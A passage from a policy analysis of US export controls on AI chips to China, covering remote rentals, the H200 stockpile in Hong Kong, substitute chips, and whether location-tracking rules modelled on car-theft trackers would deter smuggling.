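Renting is the clearest example of Chinese companies obtaining restricted computing power without moving the hardware. In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal found that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup developing AI for finance and health, was using 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips in a Jakarta data centre. An Indonesian company owned the chips, which filled 32 server racks. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes the arrangement as legal. INF Tech was using about five times as many chips as the 50 smuggled shipments probably contained. Its 2,300 chips were equivalent to over 4,600 H100s, at more than two H100s per chip.

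Public institutions were looking for rented chips too. Reuters reviewed Chinese tenders around the time Washington agreed to allow H200 sales. In one, Beihang University, which is under US sanctions and has a history of defence research, sought a supplier that could rent out H200-level computing power. Reuters concluded that Chinese organisations were increasingly renting time on restricted chips instead of importing them. By February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) was calling remote access through the cloud "a path of least resistance" for users who could not buy the chips.

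Nobody has counted these rentals, but two estimates give a rough idea of their scale. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power at the end of 2025, of which about 660,000, or a third, were smuggled. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely make up almost half of what Chinese companies have. If the share is 45 percent of everything they use at home and abroad, remote use would be about 420,000 H100-equivalents. At 50 percent, it would be about 660,000, as much as the smuggled chips. These figures are rough because the estimates have different authors and dates, but remote use is clearly too large to leave out of any assessment of the controls.

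The export controls probably caused much of this renting, because until November 2026 a Chinese company could generally rent a Blackwell chip abroad but not buy one. BIS seems to agree, saying in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. However, companies everywhere rent computing power to avoid building data centres, and some Chinese firms would have rented abroad without any controls. Figures for Chinese rentals before October 2022 would help to show how much of the renting the controls caused, but there are none.

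### New limits on subsidiaries and rentals

The United States restricted these foreign arrangements in two steps. First, in late May 2026, BIS stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips through their overseas subsidiaries, according to Datenna's *Hunter-Gatherer* (2026). For almost six months afterwards, Chinese groups found it harder to own chips abroad but could still generally rent them. This may have pushed some groups towards renting, just as the new inspections in the Philippines pushed importers into the duty-free zones. That is only a plausible guess, because no public figures show rentals before and after May.

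The second step was the remote-access rule of 19 November 2026, which requires a licence if a supplier knows that its chips are going to a data centre that does a lot of computing for Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's speed adjusted for the size of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. INF Tech's chips in Jakarta would be about six times over the limit.

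The rule also applies if an owner later begins using the chips for Chinese customers, even if that owner took no part in the original export. Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The immediate risk for them is therefore losing access to new chips, which matters most to cloud companies that plan to grow. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS makes "contestable" claims about whether past rentals of this kind were legal.

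Martin reports that Nvidia has said it will apply the remote-access rules worldwide and wants Congress to pass a law that clearly authorises them. The effect on rentals will probably not be visible until well after the February deadline. If the rules work, some Chinese demand that had moved abroad could return to smuggled chips, which would raise diversion just as location checks begin.

The rule affected shipments much faster. On 26 November, a week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro then told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). The newspaper's sources did not know whether the halt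 was temporary while the companies worked out how to comply.

This is the clearest case of enforcement causing a change, because the halt in shipments came within days and the four countries are all among the five that now need licences. But the halt is weak evidence about smuggling, since it stopped legitimate and illegitimate orders alike. It will also make location checks harder to judge, because the licence rule, the halt and Nvidia's new requirement for Fleet Intelligence all came within 12 days. If fewer chips go missing from Southeast Asia in 2027, it will be hard to tell which of the three was responsible.

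### The H200s in Hong Kong

Legal sales could compete with smuggling. Since December 2025, the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. In return, the US Treasury takes a 25 percent cut, according to WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*. By May 2026, the United States had approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

Beijing then became the main obstacle. Chinese officials reportedly told companies in July that they could have limited numbers of H200s for training AI models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. They wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). ByteDance and Tencent have received some of the first deliveries, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. But most of the licensed chips must stay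 in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them. At 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s would need 420 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers.

The figure of 600,000 comes from two people who spoke to Reuters, whose report AsiaOne carried in full as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). One person said several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent months, which is consistent with Grunewald's estimate that only about 40,000 had entered the mainland by November.

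By the end of October 2026, the unofficial asking price in mainland China for a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan (about $850,000), or about $107,000 a chip. The earlier price, about $36,000 a chip, was close to what the universities in C4ADS's records were paying, and it fits Grunewald and Fist's finding that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in 2024. Sellers wanted more than 20 million yuan for a server with Blackwell chips. If it also held eight chips, each unit of computing power cost about 50% more than with H200s.

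Reuters attributes the higher price to a shortage of authorised chips, which led Chinese buyers to seek H200s through intermediaries, rather than to the prosecutions, which could also have raised it by making smuggling riskier. Demand for AI was also surging. The prices are asking prices supplied by one person. They still show that none of the substitutes had fully met demand by October, because buyers with a good alternative would not pay three times as much.

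The US allowed sales of the H200, but it could still be smuggled because China had not approved enough imports. Three people told Reuters that small quantities had reached China by indirect routes. Nvidia's current location check would probably miss these chips, since the H200 is older than Blackwell.

### Older and weaker chips

Smugglers could turn to older chips, as car thieves in London and the Netherlands turned to older cars. Chinese buyers already want these chips. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and found that A100s, H100s, A800s and H800s still appeared in them years after the first controls. The purchases involved a network of 374 companies. Costello concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not end military access to American chips.

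Location checks did not exist, so these buyers were not switching to older chips to avoid them. They may have wanted hardware that matched their existing systems, or bought what was available. Their purchases show that older chips remain useful. But an A100 has about a third of an H100's computing power, and a buyer would need about seven A100s to replace one B200, along with more electricity and space. Supply is also limited because Nvidia now concentrates on newer designs, so smugglers would mostly have to find chips that somebody else already owns.

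The legal supply of weaker chips is much larger. In 2025 three Chinese companies ordered more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). An H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's peak computing power, so the orders amounted to about 195,000 H100-equivalents. By October 2026, after Beijing had restricted the H20, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which AsiaOne describes as less powerful and compliant with US controls. At the list price of nearly $12,000 each, the cards would cost more than $35 billion.

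If each of these cards had only a tenth of an H100's computing power, the order would still equal 300,000 H100-equivalents. The tenth is illustrative, and the conversion makes the cards look more interchangeable with H100s than they are. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, and graphics cards usually lack the fast connections that data-centre chips have. They are better suited to inference, where a smaller group of chips can answer each request. An order this large could therefore free a company's smuggled or rented chips for training without reducing its demand for more of them.

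### Chinese-made chips

Chips from Huawei and other Chinese designers are the only substitute that would put buyers beyond the reach of American controls, but their supply is limited mainly by production. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if each chip had performed as well as an H100, the total would have been less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate for chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Huawei's output may have grown since then, but Chinese factories still depend on imported chipmaking equipment, some of which the United States and its allies restrict.

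Chinese developers have also been slow to train important models on domestic chips. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on domestic chips, according to WireScreen. The rest used Nvidia chips that companies had imported, stockpiled or smuggled. To switch, developers would need to adapt their software to a different system, and in mid-2025 the best Chinese chips were still well behind the best American ones.

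The controls have given Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips, but Beijing's industrial policy would push them to do so anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology found no sign that allowing H200 sales was changing China's plans to build its own AI hardware. Even stronger evidence of Beijing's commitment to domestic chips is its decision to hold back H200s that Chinese companies want to buy. Looser enforcement would therefore probably not reverse the growth of Chinese chips, even though the controls contributed to it.

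### Which source could replace smuggled chips?

The quantities differ greatly, and some are existing stocks while others are orders or a year's production:

| Source | Reported or estimated quantity | Rough H100-equivalents | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips, 2024–25 | 466,000 chips | 660,000 | Enforcement and price |
| Chips used remotely | No count | 420,000–660,000 | Licence rule since November 2026 |
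| H200s in Hong Kong | 600,000 chips | 600,000 | Approval from Beijing |
| H200s on the mainland | 40,000 chips | 40,000 | Approval from Beijing |
| RTX Pro 5500 orders | More than 3 million cards | 300,000, if each equals a tenth of an H100 | Poorly suited to training large models |
| H20 orders, 2025 | More than 1.3 million chips | 195,000 | Chinese restrictions |
| Huawei chips, 2025 | Up to 200,000 chips | Less than 200,000 | Manufacturing capacity |
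| Older Nvidia chips | No count | A third per A100 | Supply of used chips |

The H200s in Hong Kong could replace more smuggled computing power, and sooner, than any other supply. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in about 330,000 H100-equivalents a year, so the Hong Kong stock would cover almost two years of smuggling at that rate. It would not satisfy buyers who insist on Blackwell chips, but it would probably lower the price of smuggled H200s and shrink the smugglers' market.

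Beijing can release those chips at any time. A release in 2027 could sharply reduce diversion in the first year of location checks, even if the checks had deterred nobody. Diversion could also rise while the checks were working, if Beijing kept the chips in Hong Kong and the new American rule reduced rentals.

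## Could tracking drive lawful buyers away?

Location checks could also drive away lawful customers. A cloud company in Malaysia or the Gulf may not want Americans to know where its servers are, and could buy Chinese chips instead. American chipmakers and their allies have predicted this since 2025. The Chinese government reacted badly to the idea of tracking, though it had other reasons to discourage American chips. In November 2026, foreign cloud companies and an American server seller with customers in Malaysia complained that new licensing rules and a limit on Chinese revenue would hurt or slow their business. Those complaints were not about tracking, and the server seller was willing to install tracking software.

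Losing these customers would also be displacement, but with a different cause. Smugglers avoid tracked chips because a location check could expose a crime, while lawful buyers might avoid them because of the extra work, the false alarms and a foreign government learning about their equipment. The tracker would also mainly benefit that government rather than the buyer. This problem hardly arose with cars, because American drivers chose Lojack for themselves and Ford's Mexican customers got it free.

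Lawful buyers' alternatives depend on who imposes the check. Nvidia's requirement covers only its own products, so a neocloud could avoid it by buying from AMD. The Chip Security Act would cover advanced chips from every American designer, which would leave mainly Chinese suppliers. Huawei's output is limited, so for now each AI chip it sold to a data centre in the Gulf would probably mean one fewer for a company in China. The immediate loss to the United States would be mostly commercial, but the larger danger is that foreign orders would help Huawei grow.

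### What the chip industry objects to

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), released on 3 March, opposes "blanket mandates" for security mechanisms on chips. The association's president, John Neuffer, argued that rushing complex, costly and unproven features into law could undermine global trust in American semiconductors. The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved three weeks later lets Commerce rely on audits instead. This doesn't settle the question of trust, because a foreign buyer might resent an auditor acting for the US government as much as a location signal from the chip.

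According to Transformer, trade groups asked Congress in July 2025 for a technical review before it passed any law, and wanted proof that the checks worked on a global scale. CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can get that proof without deploying the checks. It also says Nvidia has described software-based location checks as "technically feasible to develop", which fits what Bill Foster says the company told him privately. Fleet Intelligence now provides some practical experience, though probably mostly with customers who wanted the software anyway.

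The trade groups also pointed out that many data centres are "air-gapped", meaning they have no connection to outside networks. CAIS Action Fund replies that these sites could use audits or company statements. They could, but audits cost more than pings, and company statements are weaker evidence.

In Tech Policy Press, the government relations strategist Joseph Hoefer argues that the burden would fall on responsible companies, which would have to report false positives, while smugglers kept smuggling. At the failure rate in the supercomputing study, an operator with 100,000 chips would have to explain why more than one chip a day had stopped responding. That seems manageable for a company of that size if BIS accepts ordinary maintenance records as an explanation.

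Nvidia made a different argument in an August 2025 blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post is mainly about hidden access and remote shutdown. Reber calls these features a gift to hackers and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He accepts optional software that the user controls, including features like those that find a lost phone. CAIS Action Fund cites this concession to argue that Nvidia should have no objection to a ping check, which can be that kind of software.

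Chip companies also have money at stake. A chip sold to a smuggler's front company earns Nvidia about as much as one sold to an honest buyer. CAIS Action Fund values the 140,000 chips that Grunewald and Fist estimated were smuggled in 2024 at $5 billion to $7 billion. It quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". Ending smuggling would cost Nvidia less than this if other customers were waiting for the same chips. Nvidia's financial interest is a reason to look for evidence of lost buyers before accepting the sellers' forecast, though its objections could still be right.

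### Would a location check make chips easier to attack?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Act, argues that a location check gives attackers another way to compromise chips. Someone who found a flaw in the mechanism might use it to locate chips or disrupt them. American government, military and infrastructure systems use the same chip models, so a flaw in exported chips could endanger those systems too. Older chips might also keep a flaw long after engineers had fixed it in newer ones.

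CAIS Action Fund replies that AI chips already have the necessary connection, since large cloud companies rely on attestation. Operators also record each chip's temperature and power use. Power use can reveal when a company is training a model, which is arguably more sensitive than a chip's location to within 50 miles.

The added technical risk therefore looks fairly small, though not zero. Its effect on American systems depends on how engineers build the check. The June 2026 amendment excludes chips inside the United States, so software that runs only on exported chips would not affect domestic ones, but firmware shared by all chips might.

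The reply is less convincing on privacy, because a company can keep its chips' temperature readings to itself, but a location check is useful only if somebody else sees the result. CAIS Action Fund says that companies would hold the location data and report only credible evidence of diversion to the government. But the June amendment would also let Commerce keep a record of where each covered chip is and who uses it. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence as verifying the identity and location of products for BIS audits. A foreign buyer should probably assume that the US government could see the location data.

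Both Nvidia and the Center cite the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. A researcher at AT&T found a serious design flaw in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever included the chip. CAIS Action Fund objects that Clipper exposed the content of private communications, while a ping check reveals only an approximate location. This is a good answer to the security comparison, but Clipper is more relevant as evidence that a government feature can make a product hard to sell. Even so, phone makers could easily leave Clipper out, whereas buyers who want the best AI chips have few alternatives.

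The Center also expects location checks to need extra components and power, which would make American chips slower and less attractive. This seems unlikely for ping checks, which developers can add through software. Even if a check occupied an entire chip for 10 milliseconds every hour, it would lose about three millionths of its working time.

Supporters have commercial interests too. In *The Chip Security Act*, the American Security Fund and GeoComply (2026) argue that location checks are already normal in finance, where the US Treasury recommends them to help companies comply with sanctions. GeoComply, which says its technology is on more than 200 million devices, sells location services and could gain business from a tracking law. The comparison with finance shows that customers will accept a location check to get a service they want, but it is weaker evidence about a data centre owner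 who has paid billions of dollars for equipment and may distrust the government that wants the check.

### Reporting a location or switching off a chip

Buyers have much more to fear from a feature that can disable a chip than from one that only reports its location. If chips can be disabled remotely, a dispute with Washington or a successful hack could shut down a data centre. A chip that only reports its location keeps working after a failed check, even if somebody has moved it to another country.

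People on both sides of the debate have overstated what the legislation says about kill switches. The Center writes that manufacturers would "in effect" install one, but the clause it cites from the 2025 Senate bill only ordered a study of the idea. CAIS Action Fund says the Act forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that the Act does not require them.

Some researchers have proposed going further. According to the Center, a 2024 report from RAND, an American research organisation, suggested limiting how much processing a chip could do before its user had to renew a licence. RAND also suggested limiting which other chips it could communicate with, which would limit the size of the systems anyone could build from it.

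| Measure | Reports location? | Can stop or limit a chip? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bill | Yes | No, but it orders a study of the idea |
| June 2026 amendment | If Commerce chooses a method that does | Not required |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Yes | Nvidia has not announced any such function |
| Foster's planned bill | Not its main purpose | Yes, through a licence check before the chip connects |
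| RAND's licensing proposal | Not necessarily | Yes, when the licence runs out |

Of the current legislative proposals, only Foster's would stop a chip from working.

That may not reassure a foreign buyer completely. Data centres use their chips for years, and Congress could later require a disabling feature. The buyer would also need to trust that the software only reports. Nvidia has published the code for Fleet Intelligence, which should help customers check what it does. But even a simple report gives the United States some power over the buyer, because Nvidia could refuse to sell more chips to a buyer that fails a check.

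### How China responded

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over the H20, a weaker chip that Washington had just allowed the company to sell in China again. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting evidence, and cited American lawmakers' calls for "tracking and positioning" functions on exported chips. Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* connects this to the Chip Security Act.

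The regulator treated tracking and remote shutdown as a single threat. It said American AI experts had disclosed that both technologies "have matured" in Nvidia's chips, according to Business Today's *China’s Cyberspace Agency Summons Nvidia Over H20 AI Chip Security Risks* (2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor or kill switch. Reber's blog post followed within a week. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) describes the post as an effort to reassure regulators and the public.

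The summons shows that a tracking proposal can harm an American company before becoming law. Congress had not passed the bill, and the H20 was on sale without a compulsory tracker. But it is hard to know how much the bill influenced Beijing. According to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the government was already using funding, tax incentives and direct pressure to get Chinese companies to buy domestic processors. A security warning about the H20 served that same policy by giving those companies a reason to avoid an American chip.

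Chinese companies still wanted American hardware, as their large orders for Nvidia's graphics cards in 2026 show. The Chinese government, rather than the buyers, was mainly responsible for keeping American chips out.

China's reaction is also a poor guide to how other customers would behave, because American tracking is meant to keep chips away from China. A Malaysian or European company might object to American oversight, but it isn't the target. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify locations, but argues that a government mandate would make foreign buyers worry about Washington's control over American AI. If so, customers might accept a check from Nvidia that they would refuse from the Commerce Department. Nvidia's tool makes this distinction less clear, because its records support government audits.

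### Could tracking lead to more exports?

CAIS Action Fund argues that tracking would help American companies keep their customers. Without it, the government can either block sales to whole regions where smuggling is common or allow them and accept that some chips will reach China. Blocking sales pushes lawful buyers towards Chinese suppliers. If a buyer could prove that its chips had stayed put, BIS would have less reason to refuse that buyer.

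Whether tracking would help or hurt exports depends on BIS as well as on the buyers. Suppose customers in one region want 100,000 chips a year and BIS approves 60 percent of the sales. If tracking persuaded BIS to approve 90 percent, exports would rise as long as fewer than a third of the buyers refused to accept tracked chips. If approvals stayed at 60 percent, every buyer that left would reduce exports.

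There is some reason to think BIS would make this trade. The exemption in its November 2026 rule shows it was already willing to relax a requirement in return for information, at least for American companies. The June amendment raises the possibility of looser controls for countries that receive tracked chips, but does not commit BIS to them.

Location checks would help less where BIS is worried about rentals, because it would also need evidence about who was using the chips.

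### What buyers have done so far

Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, the server seller with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the new American rules were "another hurdle". His company has honest customers there who had already passed background checks and now face more compliance requirements. He worried about "vilifying an entire region". But he objected mainly to the licence rules, and was willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers. This is one seller's opinion, given on the day of Nvidia's announcement, but it supports the argument that buyers would accept tracking in return for access.

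Foreign cloud companies have complained more strongly about another of Nvidia's rules. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia requires them to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. One response was, "It will definitely hurt business." A company that rents mainly to Chinese customers has reason to object to this rule whether or not anyone tracks its chips.

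Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds also weakens the forecast that many buyers would leave. In August 2025 the company had defended software that was optional. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that calls the new compliance programme a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia would be unlikely to impose tracking voluntarily if it expected many neoclouds to leave over it. But it announced the requirement three days before Huang testified to the Senate about chips reaching China, so it may have thought that refusing would do it more harm than losing customers.

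The forecasts are tentative. The Center says that countries "may begin turning to alternative suppliers", and Transformer says that a mandate "could trigger an international exodus". Neither names a customer that has left. The Gulf would be a serious test, because its state investment funds have made deals with American companies to build AI data centres and could afford to look for other suppliers. The effect will be harder to measure in Southeast Asia, because Nvidia's halt to server shipments there could also reduce orders in 2027.

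## Do the findings on car theft hold for AI chips?

The car studies are a fair guide to which chips smugglers would avoid, but not to how much smuggling would stop. If a law covers named chips, smugglers can look for others, as Mexican thieves did when Ford fitted trackers in only four states. Smugglers can't avoid tracked shipments if they don't know which ones carry trackers, and Lojack was so useful in American cities because thieves couldn't tell which cars had it. But Lojack also depended on owners who wanted their cars back and police who could recover them, and a smuggled chip may have neither.

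### A public rule resembles the Mexican programme

The Chip Security Act would publicly define which chips it covers, much as Ford's dealers advertised which models had trackers. The Mexican result suggests that diversion of the covered chips would fall a lot, and that some of it would shift to the most similar chips without location verification.

Chip buyers have more substitutes to choose from than Mexican car thieves, who seem to have wanted parts for particular models. Most software for Nvidia's newest chips also runs on the previous generation, only more slowly, so a company that can't get B200s can use a larger number of H100s. It can also rent chips, an option that buyers of car parts don't have. BIS's November rule may make renting harder, but both alternatives still point to more displacement than in Mexico.

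The Act's broader coverage, however, suggests the opposite. Ford kept selling the same models without trackers in 28 states, whereas the Act would apply to new exports to every foreign country, unless Commerce set weaker rules for some regions. Most untracked chips would then be those already abroad, a stock that ages and shrinks like the older cars that thieves turned to in London and the Netherlands. Displacement should therefore be worst in the first few years.

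Gonzalez-Navarro argues that higher levels of government should handle very mobile crimes such as car theft, because a single state has little reason to care about thefts it pushes across its border. By the same logic, one rule for all of Southeast Asia would be better than a rule for Malaysia alone. The article also suggests that protecting one area increases demand for protection next door. That seems unlikely with chips, because diverted orders bring business to the country that receives them, whereas car thieves displaced from Jalisco created more victims in other Mexican states. Pressure for wider coverage would therefore have to come from the US government.

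### Hidden trackers resemble American Lojack

If smugglers can't tell which shipments carry the secret trackers that Reason describes, the Lojack result predicts that little smuggling will shift from tracked shipments to untracked ones, and that the trackers may protect both somewhat.

As with the chop shops, a ring that sends many shipments is likely to send at least one with a tracker, even if few shipments have one. The authorities also put trackers in suspicious shipments rather than random ones, which raises the ring's risk further.

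Lojack was better publicised, however. Thieves knew that drivers could buy it and that police used it to raid chop shops. Smugglers know about the secret trackers mainly from one news report. To deter smugglers with the trackers, the government will probably need to publicise some convictions without revealing how it chooses which shipments to track. Even if the trackers deter smugglers, their customers can still rent chips without moving them.

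Mexico also ended up with a mixture of the two designs once some owners stopped paying for the recovery service. Thieves couldn't tell which owners had stopped, and theft stayed almost as low as before. Gonzalez-Navarro describes the tracker as gradually becoming unobservable within a publicly known group of cars. Regulators could copy this deliberately by publishing which chips are covered and keeping secret which of them inspectors would check.

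### Who reports a missing chip?

Lojack depends on the car's owner to report the theft. The company says police then recover 90 percent of the cars within 24 hours. When a chip's buyer is part of the smuggling scheme, nobody reports the chip missing. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) describes two unrelated cases from March 2026 that exposed the use of shell companies, fake compliance audits and intermediaries in Southeast Asia. A fake audit can be worse than no word from the buyer, because the exporter may still believe that every chip is where it should be.

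Smuggled chips have no victim to report the loss, which weakens deterrence most for methods that rely on the buyer's word, such as the company statements that the Act would allow. Ping checks are less affected because they run whether or not anyone reports a loss. But when a chip stops responding to pings, investigators will need an explanation, and the buyer is the obvious person to ask.

Grunewald and Fist suggest paying others to report smuggling. They propose rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that has helped to collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. They would also let private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. A smuggler's employees could then profit from reporting the crime, an incentive that location checks can't provide.

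### Chips that nobody can bring back

The most serious weakness in the comparison is probably that BIS can't seize a chip from a server room in China. Lojack hurt thieves because it led to the recovery of stolen cars. A thief who stole a car with Lojack usually lost it, often before selling it, whereas a smuggler may have been paid weeks before a chip fails its first location check.

An alert is therefore useful mainly for tracing the companies that handled the chip, many of which are in places where American or local authorities can act. Secret trackers are closer to Lojack in this respect, because they report while the goods are still moving, when the authorities may be able to stop the shipment.

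### Buyers with a government behind them

Some buyers of smuggled chips are publicly funded institutions. C4ADS (2026) found Chinese universities among them, and Russia's experience suggests that a government will pay several times the normal price for goods it badly needs. Smugglers can therefore charge their customers for the extra risk, which weakens deterrence.

In an example with invented numbers, a smuggler buys a server for $100,000. If the deal fails, the smuggler gets nothing for the server and loses another $200,000 in penalties and future business. With a 10 percent chance of failure, the smuggler has to charge about $133,000 to break even. If tracking raises that chance to 20 percent, the break-even price rises to $175,000. A startup with a fixed budget could then buy 24 percent fewer servers, but a military laboratory might pay the higher price. Tracking could therefore reduce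 smuggling while having the least effect on the buyers who most concern the US government.

The Chinese government doesn't always support the smugglers' customers, though. It has kept in Hong Kong hundreds of thousands of H200s that Chinese companies would like to use.

### Rings that need repeat supply

Organised smugglers are easier to deter in one way, because they handle more goods and so are more likely to encounter a tracker. Many car thieves are joyriders who take one car, which has little chance of containing one, whereas chip smugglers work for profit and can deal in large orders. Grunewald and Fist cite one smuggler who handled an order of 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, and another who arranged an order worth $103 million. Such large customers also need a lot of hardware. Tavenner notes that the 450,000 chips in one estimate of two years' smuggling would fill only one or two of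 the leading AI supercomputers.

A ring that needs repeat supply risks losing its supplier with every order. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 percent of diverted orders cause an alert and that BIS follows up one alert in ten quickly enough to cut off the supplier. The ring then has an 8 percent chance of losing its supplier with each order, and can place about 12 orders on average before it does. If BIS follows up half of the alerts that quickly, the average falls to two or three. An alert system with few investigators may therefore not deter smugglers much.

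Professionals are also better at adapting. Immobilisers in the Netherlands did less to protect the cars that professional thieves wanted, and in the Philippines the largest importers had the most to gain from switching to the duty-free zones. A smuggler who can set up another front company within days loses little when a supplier drops the old one. Losing suppliers will hurt such smugglers only if exporters recognise the same people behind the new company.

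### What has to follow an alert

Avellar and Grunewald stress that location checks detect violations but do not enforce anything by themselves. They recommend an investigation whenever there is reason to suspect a violation, and enforcement action if the investigation confirms it. According to AI Frontiers, supporters argue that location data would help regulators spot suspicious activity and use their limited resources more efficiently.

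Those resources are already stretched. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the agency's enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle" (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). In fiscal year 2026, the enforcement unit had $122 million, 299 positions and 25 officials stationed overseas to police every kind of export control. Kessler asked for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials overseas for 2027, and said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger".

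BIS has grown slowly in the past. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose by 45 percent, from 403 to 585. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for its workforce. For 2027 the administration requested $450 million for all of BIS, which Avellar and Grunewald say would still not be enough. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million, 8 percent less than the request.

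A tracking system could easily add to the backlog. If a million chips abroad had location checks and failed at the rate in the supercomputing study, about 4,500 a year would stop responding because of ordinary faults, or 15 for every position in the enforcement unit. Exporters would have to explain most of these failures before the cases reached BIS.

More leads could still help an overloaded agency if they were better than the ones it has. Suppose BIS can carry out 200 investigations a year and one in 20 of its present leads turns out to be smuggling, so it confirms ten cases. If it investigated 200 alerts about missing chips instead, and one in five turned out to be smuggling, it would confirm 40. Nobody knows the real success rates, but a serial number and a list of sellers should give an investigator a better start than a vague tip.

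### Penalties and profits

Kessler said that BIS imposed $16 million in penalties in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, and that by July 2026 its administrative penalties were already double the previous year's amount. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) adds that pending legislation could raise fines further, while the government has cut back its training and outreach. Less training may leave honest sellers worse at recognising a front company, just as the penalties for missing one rise.

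The three largest civil cases that Kessler named did not involve AI chips:

- Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over the illegal rerouting of chipmaking equipment.
- Cadence Design Systems received a $95 million penalty over exports of chip design software.
- Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over the diversion of microelectronics and automotive software.

Server makers and distributors are established companies with money and reputations to protect. A fine large enough to worry them may not deter a front company that has no money. Large fines should therefore deter smuggling mostly by making the established companies more careful about their customers. Prison sentences and the loss of supply probably matter more for the smugglers themselves.

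Information about smugglers' profits is scarce and somewhat contradictory. Grunewald and Fist's estimate for three reported cases implies profits of over $110 million, yet they also found that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones. If the smugglers' markup was 10 percent, they would have needed about $1.2 billion in sales to earn that much. At a markup of 100 percent, the top of Epoch AI's range, $220 million would have been enough. If the orders for $120 million and $103 million were among the three cases, they would fit the higher markup better, but smugglers may also have bought their chips below the usual price.

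The penalty needed to deter a smuggler depends on the expected profit and the chance of being fined. If a smuggler expects to earn $10 million and sees a one in ten chance of a fine, only a fine above $100 million will deter them. If tracking raises the chance to one in four, a fine above $40 million is enough. Grunewald and Fist estimate that several documented cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. The law already seems to allow large enough penalties, so the chance of facing one is the weaker part of deterrence.

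Cutting off supply can work much faster than a prosecution. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed long before prosecutors charged anyone with diverting chips on its behalf. A chipmaker could likewise stop selling to a customer after a failed location check. It could also cut off an honest customer by mistake, so customers would need a quick way to show that a missing chip had only broken down.

CSET concludes that location checks would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs. Feldgoise told Tavenner that these costs could deter some smuggling, "but exactly how much is unknowable". Car theft was easier to study because Mexican insurers recorded thefts the same way before and after trackers were introduced. But location checks would change how many diversions come to light, so known cases could rise even while smuggling fell. The leads would still be useful, and Feldgoise expects them to help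 BIS write more targeted rules as well as pursue individual smugglers.

### Should inspectors announce their visits?

The Act would let Commerce decide whether audits are a surprise. Rehman argues that they must be a surprise, because a dishonest operator could otherwise prepare for them. This argument is based on common sense rather than a trial with chips, but the car studies support it because they found that criminals avoid protection they can see.

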